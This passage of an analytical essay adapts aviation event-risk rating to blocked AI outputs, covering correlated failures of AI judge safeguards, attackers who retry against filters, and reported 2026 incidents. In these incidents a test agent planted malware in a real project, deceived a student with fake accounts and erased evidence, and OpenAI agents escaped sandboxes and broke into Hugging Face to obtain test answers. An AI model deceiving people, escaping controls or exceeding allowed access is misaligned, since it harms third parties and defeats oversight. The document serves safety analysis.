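These figures are rough. The filter rates come from GPT-5.6, so the last row assumes that Astra's filters are equally good. Both rows for case B also assume that refusal training fails independently of the filters, but a disguise that fools a filter may well fool the model too, so the true chances for case B are probably higher. Still, the example shows that an analyst can't rate case B by counting layers. With the older model, refusal training contributes almost nothing against an attack, so I would move the event to "limited".

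On these figures, harmful text was about 300 times as likely to reach the user in case A as in case B with Astra, but the index is only ten times as high.

### Case C: layers that proved themselves

In case C, the model wrote the answer, so refusal training failed and is not counted. Three other layers flagged the conversation. The first to act was the stopping barrier, and the analyst knows that the other two also detected the danger. She would choose "effective" and rate the event 50, the same as case B.

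The two ratings rest on very different evidence, though. In case B, she relies on average failure rates for the untested layers. In case C, she doesn't need to ask how often the output filter misses such answers, because it caught this one. A failed barrier and three tested ones can therefore justify more confidence than four barriers when only one has acted.

Before giving full credit, she still has to check whether each layer would have blocked the answer or only flagged it, and whether the layers rely on the same blocking mechanism. An account review that only queues the conversation for Monday morning would not have stopped the answer on Saturday. If all three layers send their verdicts to the same software and it crashes, the user gets the answer despite three correct flags.

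Three flags are also weak evidence of how the filters would handle the next request. An undisguised answer about a famous pathogen will probably set off every filter, so the layers may have agreed only because the case was easy. This doesn't affect the ERC rating, which concerns only the past event, but it would matter to an analyst who wanted to use case C as evidence in a SIRA assessment of future requests.

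### Known and assumed barriers in ERCS

The European scheme has labels for this difference. An ERCS analyst would mark the untested layers in case B as "remaining assumed" and the layers that flagged the answer in case C as "remaining known". But both labels add the barrier's full weight to the score, so the score does not reflect the difference.

ERCS has no weights for AI safeguards, so I derived those in the next table from the failure rates above. In the European scheme, two points of weight correspond to a tenfold reduction in risk, so a layer that fails with probability *p* gets a weight of about −2 log₁₀ *p*. The input filter gets 2, Astra's refusal training 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal training 0. The output filter gets 1 because it has to work after the input filter has missed. I gave account review the lowest weight, 1. The severity is X, for more than 100 possible deaths.

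| Case | Weights counted | Rating | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | X1, red | 100,000 |
| B with GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4 | X2, red | 10,000 |
| B with GPT-6 Astra | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4, yellow | 100 |
| C | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | X2, red | 10,000 |

Case C comes out a hundred times worse than case B with Astra, although the analyst has seen the safeguards in case C catch the answer and is guessing about most of the safeguards in case B. This happens because ERCS gives a barrier its usual weight even when the analyst knows what it did. ERC's vague columns do better here because they let her use what she knows.

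The labels are still useful as a warning. In case B with Astra, five of the seven points rest on assumptions. If the analyst later learns that the customer was using GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the rating moves from X4 to X2 and its value rises a hundredfold.

An AI developer can often test how the remaining layers would have performed instead of assuming it. Nobody can fly the same near-collision again without the warning system, but a developer can resend the same request with the input filter switched off and see what the other layers do. The developer should do this many times, because a model's answers vary. If 100 repeats produce no harmful answer, the developer can be 95% confident that the remaining layers fail less than about 3% of the time on that request.

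Anthropic did something similar after a cybersecurity test went wrong in July 2026. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the situation with newer models and said they began the same attack far less often. Such replays are relevant to future risk because they show how a different model would have behaved. For an ERC rating, the developer should use the model and settings that were in place at the time.

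### Which judgement matters most?

So far, the analyst has assumed a catastrophic accident and counted only the developer's layers. The table changes these assumptions one at a time, then together.

| Assumption | A, weak filter | A, robust filter | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic outcome, developer's layers only | 502 | 102 | 50 | 50 |
| Catastrophic outcome, outside defences move the event one column | 102 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
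| Minor outcome, developer's layers only | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Minor outcome, outside defences move the event one column | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The possible outcome affects the index most. Changing it from catastrophic to minor divides every index by about 25, while a more robust filter or a layer of outside defences divides the index for case A by five at most. An answer that could have caused only minor harm scores 20 even if a weak last filter was all that stopped it, while a request about a microbe that faced strong defences scores 50.

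But the outcome affects all the cases about equally, so it doesn't change their order. To compare two blocked answers about the same subject, an analyst should focus on the barriers, but to decide which of a thousand to look at first, she should read them and ask what harm they could have done.

That judgement is hard even for the microbe, because a novice who tries to grow a pathogen at home may be more likely to infect himself than to start an outbreak. Under ERC, the event is rated by its most credible accident. If that is the novice infecting himself, it would be a major accident, and case A would score 101. An ERCS analyst, who considers how many people could have died, would probably still rate the event as an outbreak. The answer may also have been wrong, or no more detailed than a textbook, in which case the event belongs in the bottom row. The analyst can at least show the blocked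 text to a biologist, whereas airline analysts have to imagine the accident that didn't happen.

A supplier's checks on orders count as a barrier outside the developer's system, but the developer can't test them, and the same checks stand behind every answer its chatbot gives about microbes. If the analyst always counts them, a blocked answer on that subject will rarely score 502, however weak the developer's last filter was. I think she should record the score both with and without outside defences, since the score without them shows how close the developer's own system came to failing.

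The rating also determines what the developer does next. If case A scores 502, it is red, and the developer should immediately find out why two layers missed the request and whether the same disguise has worked in other conversations. If it scores 102, the response depends on where the developer sets the boundaries between bands. Cases B and C are yellow and require further assessment.

Rating every blocked request this way would quickly become unworkable for a popular chatbot. The catastrophic row has no green cell, so a person would need to look at every blocked request about a dangerous microbe, including the thousands that students and novelists might make. A fixed rating for common requests, or a higher yellow band, would let the developer concentrate on events like case A, in which layers had failed.

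### The maintainer who refused

A real event is harder to rate. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had been trying for days to plant malicious code in software unrelated to the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a person rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

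The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, and its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the model's full capability. AISI's instructions also mistakenly told the agent that the intended route was off limits, as Constantin reports.

After its other attempts failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a code-sharing website. It searched GitHub for the project it believed the machine downloaded software from and chose myNetwork, a network-scanning program whose developer had no connection to the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent made this mistake because the domain in the developer's email address also happened to appear in the test network's records.

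The agent then submitted a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if the project's maintainer accepts it. The change looked like a routine bug fix but contained hidden malware. Tampering with software to reach its users is called a supply-chain attack.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the malware by chance. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters report, he had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects he could improve to strengthen his CV. When he posted a warning on the project's page, the agent replied that the code was harmless and created a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first. Demir began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him check it, and stood by his warning.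 The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change.

The agent kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The Record reports that after Demir's warning, the agent rewrote its code history to remove the evidence and timed its fake endorsements to look independent. The agent also emailed malicious files to the maintainer and another developer to try to steal the credentials it needed to approve the change itself. Constantin adds that it continued even after being told that its targets were real.

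### What accident was credible?

ARMS wrote the rows of its matrix for injuries and damaged aircraft, so an analyst has to adapt them to computer attacks. She might call the infection of a few personal computers minor, a break-in at several companies major, and catastrophic an attack like NotPetya, which paralysed institutions across Ukraine in 2017. Security experts told Reuters that supply-chain attacks can have such far-reaching effects. But the agent was targeting one machine in a test network, and myNetwork is one developer's network scanner. I would call the most credible outcome minor, or major if companies use the program on their own networks.

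The malware changed during the event, which complicates the rating. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports AISI as saying that earlier versions could have compromised developers or users who ran them, while the final version relied on an address inside the test network and would not have worked anywhere else. An analyst who looked only at the final version would wrongly conclude that no accident was possible and rate the event 1. The maintainer could have accepted a working version earlier. When the danger changes during an event, it is sensible to rate the most dangerous moment.

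### Was the refusal a barrier or luck?

Most of the barriers that one would expect around an AI agent were missing or had failed.

| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model's training | Did not keep it from attacking and deceiving real people |
| Anthropic's cyber filters | AISI had switched them off |
| Limits on internet access | AISI had left access open |
| Monitoring of the agent's actions as it worked | AISI did not have it for this test |
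| GitHub's sign-up checks | The agent got round them with Tor and a proxy service |
| The maintainer's approval | Kept the code out, after Demir's warning |

GitHub users can't change a project without its maintainer's approval, and one purpose of that rule is to keep out bad code. The approval step was therefore a barrier, even though AISI had no control over it. A barrier can depend on a person, since ERC also counts pilots testing their controls before take-off.

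Demir's case is different, since nobody had asked him to review the change and he was there because his job applications had failed. Open-source software relies on strangers reading the code, but a small project can't expect one to come along on the right day, run the code safely and hold out against two people who insist that he is wrong. By the test ARMS applies to pilots, his intervention was luck, like the crew's chance sighting of the microlight.

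The rating then depends on what the maintainer would have done without Demir. AISI writes that a human reviewer caught the code, which suggests the approval step worked. In the Reuters account, Demir caught it and the maintainer agreed with him later. Both accounts can be true, since the maintainer made the final decision, but they put the output in different columns.

| If Demir had not been there | Column | Minor outcome | Major outcome |
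|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer would have refused anyway | Minimal | 20 | 101 |
| The maintainer would have accepted the code | Not effective | 100 | 500 |

I lean towards "not effective". The agent had hidden the malware in a plausible fix and was ready to invent supporters, and a maintainer who received only praise for the change would have had little reason to suspect it. The agent was also trying to steal the credentials that would have let it skip the maintainer altogether. An analyst could argue for "minimal" because the maintainer might have tested the code before accepting it, and any users who installed the update had some defences of their own. AISI's assessment that the margin was narrow in several cases and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" fits either rating.

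### What each rating would have led to

A rating of 20 is yellow and would have required AISI to look into the event further. A rating of 500 is red and would have required an immediate investigation. The response to a rating of 100 or 101 would have depended on the bands AISI had chosen. With a rating of 1, based on the final version of the malware, the event would have gone into a database.

AISI didn't use ERC, but it responded as if the event were red. Within about an hour of the alert it had stopped all the test runs and isolated the machines, and it then suspended its staff's access to the most capable models. It also reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Two came from GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from Mythos 5. One agent had left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and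 later agents found and used them. An organisation that had filed the pull request as harmless might never have discovered this, which is a good reason to choose the higher cell when in doubt.

All of these ratings are for an agent with no filters and open internet access. AISI stresses that the public can't get the models set up that way, so the ratings don't show how close an ordinary customer's agent would come to the same accident.

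AISI can't train the maintainers of other people's software, so it is adding barriers earlier in the sequence. It plans finer control over which websites an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. If these had been in place in July and the network controls had stopped the agent from reaching GitHub, the monitoring and the maintainer's approval would still have remained. The attempt would then have scored 2 in the minor row or 10 in the major row, provided the agent couldn't have got round the monitoring in the same way as the network controls.

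## Do the method's assumptions hold for AI systems?

ERC relies on some facts about aviation that its makers had little reason to question. Airlines often have barriers that work in quite different ways, wind and worn brakes don't look for weak points, a safety department handles hundreds of events a month, and accident records show what each kind of event can turn into. None of these conditions fully holds for AI systems. An analyst can correct for some of these differences, but not all.

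### Do AI safeguards fail together?

As with the tests of the flight controls, if a tenth of their failures had a shared cause, three layers that each miss one harmful output in 100 would together miss about one in 1,000, not the one in a million that multiplying their miss rates gives. Multiplying in this way can make a collection of AI safety techniques look almost perfect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the chance that all the techniques fail is one in ten billion, but only if the failures are independent, and argues that the techniques may share weaknesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

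In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five safeguards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose. The set included 560 actions that a safeguard should block, and Yang recorded which of these each safeguard missed. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models that judged each action.

| Pair of safeguards | Misses alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
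|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together let through almost five times as many dangerous actions as the multiplication predicts. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a shared-cause fraction of about 0.46, far above the 0.1 that NASA's Jones suggests for redundant equipment. But the patterns and the judge failed together about as often as independent layers would.

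Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If *P* is the measured chance that all the layers miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, then

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. Across all the pairs he tested, two judges counted as between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the patterns with one judge counted as between 1.8 and 2.1. All four judges together counted as fewer than two. A judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek together counted as about 1.3 layers, so using judges from different companies hardly helped.

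Some of this happens because certain actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the extra joint failures, depending on how he measures it, and he can't explain the rest. An analyst rating a blocked action doesn't need that explanation, because the second judge adds little protection if both find the same actions hard.

Language models also make similar mistakes on other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting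 errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which five models wrote programs for the same problems, and a majority vote achieved less than half of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. Spotting a dangerous output is a different task, but these results suggest that a second model may become a poorer backup as models improve.

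The best repair is to combine safeguards that work differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt. One classifier reads the conversation, and a much simpler one reads the guarded model's internal activity. The two seem to pick up different signs of harm, so together they can detect more than either can alone.

A different mechanism isn't enough by itself, though. Yang's text patterns missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set involving cloud systems and login credentials, which the patterns hadn't been written to cover. He then added patterns for cloud systems, which cut this layer's overall miss rate by a fifth. The assembled safeguards caught nothing new, because the AI judges had already caught the actions that the new patterns caught.

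Testing the assembled system avoids some of these problems. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that in five of six combinations on an older open model, the combined safeguards let through more attacks than separate tests had predicted. An ERC analyst without such a test should treat several AI judges as little more than one barrier. If one judge stopped an output and two similar judges were behind it, the output may belong in the "limited" column, even though three layers remained.

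### What if the hazard tries again?

Unlike hazards such as windshear, deliberate attackers search for gaps in the barriers. ARMS lists security as a separate kind of risk from flight safety, so an airline that rates flight-safety events can mostly leave attackers out. An AI developer has to include them, because many of the outputs its filters block are ones that somebody was trying to get.

If a filter misses a harmful output with probability *q*, the chance that it misses at least one of *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a filter that misses one in 100, this chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. For a filter that misses one in 10,000, it is 63% after 10,000 attempts, which a user could make with a simple program.

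Real attempts aren't independent. A user who sends the same blocked request 100 times will probably get the same result each time. But a user, unlike a worn brake, can learn from each refusal. If she does, she succeeds more often than the formula predicts, and once she finds a way through she can use it again.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to defeat Anthropic's filters, and their results show that a miss rate is a poor guide to how well a filter stops a determined user. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. An older system had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 queries, or one in about 53,000. A newer one, which judged each answer together with the prompt, had two in 226,000, or one in 113,000. But once a tester has found a weakness, the miss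 rate rises from about one in 100,000 to more than five in eight.

The time an attacker needs is a more useful measure. In the older system, four attacks worked on all eight questions, and the testers took an average of 27 hours to find each. In the newer one, the only such attack took 100 hours to find. Nobody found one in Anthropic's final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the paid programme beat an intermediate version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

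A filter's strength also depends on the attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one guard model let through 3% of the attacks by one automated attacker and 19% of those by another, though the second had used only a thirtieth as many attempts to find its attacks. Such a barrier has no single robustness value that an analyst could look up in a table.

ERC can handle repeated attempts if analysts change what they count as an event. In aviation, the sequence ends when a barrier stops it, and the aircraft lands. When a filter blocks an answer, the user may try again a minute later. An analyst should therefore treat all of one user's attempts towards one goal as a single event, which ends when the user gives up or the developer ends the user's access. Account limits then count as a barrier. If a developer suspends accounts after ten blocked attempts, the chance of getting past the filter that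 misses one in 100 drops from 63% to about 10%. A user who can open ten accounts gets 100 attempts, which raises the chance to 63% again.

Agents can also retry and share what they learn. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes agents doing this in July, when the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents worked in separate test environments, but all could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave notes for one another, so a weakness or password that one agent found became available to the rest. Some agents reached the internet through a flaw in the same service and then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to their test.

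The agents also had a reason to keep trying. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI found that agents that spent longer on a task were more likely to join in. A barrier will therefore face many more attempts from an agent with an impossible task than from one that finishes quickly.

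The separate environments shared a service and, by design, often a password, so they were less independent as barriers than they looked. Rausand calls such shared features coupling factors. An analyst should rate the group's attempts as one event, because one agent's success could help hundreds of others, and should count the shared service as one barrier however many environments connect to it. OpenAI now wants several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, and says nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust.

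The incident also moved fast. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. ARMS allows a day or two for a first rating, which would have left little time to act. Under OpenAI's new, much quicker rule, responders should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This is close to rating every such alert red until somebody proves otherwise.

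### Thousands of events a day

If a chatbot's safeguards block 10,000 outputs a day that could have led to a catastrophe, and several good layers remain each time, each event scores 50 and the day's total is 500,000. That equals the total for 200 catastrophic accidents avoided only by luck, which score 2500 each. Adding up index values gives too much weight to well-protected events in aviation too, but an airline doesn't have 10,000 of them in a day.

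The total would also depend heavily on how the developer sets its filters. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for a predecessor. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that is 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. If every flag scored 50, the total would fall 87%, from 1.9 million to 250,000, without any change in what users asked for. The new system was also harder to defeat, but a developer could get the same drop by making the old filter less sensitive, which would make the service more dangerous.

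A large total can also hide the few events that matter. In the invented example below, the number of outputs that only the last filter stopped quadruples overnight.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped with several good layers left (50 each) | 9,995 | 9,980 |
| Stopped by a weak last filter (502 each) | 5 | 20 |
| ERC total | 502,260 | 509,040 |

The total rises by about 1%, which nobody would notice. Counting the events in each cell would reveal the change, as it would for an airline. A developer should also divide the counts by the number of attempts. Software can assign outputs to the common cells, and people can read the 20 that reached the last filter.

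The software will misrate some outputs, and a random sample is unlikely to include the worst of them. If an analyst checks 300 of the day's 10,000 outputs and finds none misrated, she can be 95% confident that the software misrates fewer than 1%. Up to 100 outputs a day could still be misrated, and any of them could be the dangerous one.

The developer also has to decide what counts as an event. In one version of Anthropic's system, a lightweight classifier sent about 10% of all traffic to a stronger one, which made the decision. If each referral counted as an event, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would record a million events a day, nearly all of them false alarms. It makes more sense to record an event only when a safeguard stops something, or when someone later finds that it should have.

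High volume gives AI services one advantage over airlines. An airline may never see the roughly 300 cases it needs to test a barrier for a rare emergency, but a large AI service can collect that many in a day. It can then measure how often an early layer misses something that a later layer catches. This doesn't work for the last layer, since an output that gets past it leaves no record unless somebody notices the harm. Crashes are investigated, but a developer may never learn what someone did with a harmful answer.

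### Which accident, when there have been so few?

An airline analyst can draw on decades of accident investigations to answer ERC's first question, and ARMS also used insurance data to set the ratio between ERC's rows. There have been too few severe AI harms to provide either kind of evidence. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, so before July 2026 an analyst had no known accident of that kind to pick.

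On 8 May, an agent that OpenAI had cut off from the internet tried to get out through the package service and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The test ended only after the service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

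An analyst rating the event of 26 May might have imagined agents breaking into outside companies and called that a major accident. She would then have rated the event 500, or 101 if she counted the companies' own security as a barrier. Another analyst who knew the same facts about the barriers, but saw only agents breaking a rule about internet access, would have chosen the bottom row and rated the event 1.

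Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI agrees that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the importance of the agents' messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The account of May and June is OpenAI's own, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July.

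The lack of AI accidents is less of an obstacle than it seems, because many of the harms have already happened without AI. Hackers have broken into companies, and disease has spread through cities. An analyst can use records of those events to choose a row. But the records don't show how much an AI output would have contributed, so the blocked answer about a microbe could plausibly score anything from 1 to 502.

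A developer can at least make the choice consistent by deciding it in advance. The European scheme does this for aviation by deriving severity from the type of accident and the size of the aircraft. A developer's specialists could agree, for example, that any agent that gets out of a test environment counts as a potential major accident. The event of 26 May would then have been red or close to it, whatever the person on call imagined. But many harmless escapes would also get high ratings, and staff would have to investigate them. The table of agreed ratings would also need regular revision. Since July, revisions could draw on the OpenAI incident and on the one in which a student caught malware that an agent had submitted during a British government test.

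Some harms don't come from any single event. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence but warns that they are unlikely to be enough, because such methods focus on preventing accidents. If a chatbot gives slightly misleading medical advice to a million people, an analyst could rate every answer as minor and miss the combined harm. ERC has no row for this kind of harm, and a better list of accidents wouldn't add one.

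### What carries over

Rating an event by the layers that remained doesn't require them to be independent. The analyst has to estimate a single probability, that all the remaining layers would also have failed, given what had already happened. This estimate matters more when the layers are dependent, because that is when counting them is most misleading.

An ERC analyst still has to establish what each layer would have done. In Yang's test, one AI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking or allowing them. If a referral counts as a catch, that judge missed 1.4% of the actions and was the best of the four. If it counts as a miss, the judge missed 9.8% and was unremarkable. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on this choice. The analyst can settle it for each event by checking whether anybody was there to receive the referral and whether the action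 would have waited for an answer.

Ignoring failed layers also makes sense for AI systems, as long as the analyst asks whether the remaining layers share the failed layers' weakness, as she would for the flight controls. The following figures, from Yang's counts, show how much the answer depends on how similar the layers are.

| Layer that failed | Layer that remained | Its usual miss rate | Its miss rate after the failure |
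|---|---|---|---|
| An AI judge | Another AI judge | 10.5% | 49% |
| Text patterns | An AI judge | 10.5% | 9% |

After the text patterns miss an action, the judge is about as reliable as usual, so the analyst can ignore that failure and rate the judge on its normal record. The 9% figure is rough because it rests on only seven cases. After one AI judge misses an action, however, the other catches it only about half the time. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 imply roughly the same for an output filter after the input filter has failed, at least on hard biology cases. An analyst who ignored the first judge's miss would assume the second judge misses one action in ten rather than about one in two, and would probably put the event one column too far towards "effective".

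Yang didn't test an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, and he warns that his results offer no assurance against one. An attacker who knows the text patterns can write an action that matches none of them. If such an attacker caused the event, the analyst should treat even the 9% as optimistic.
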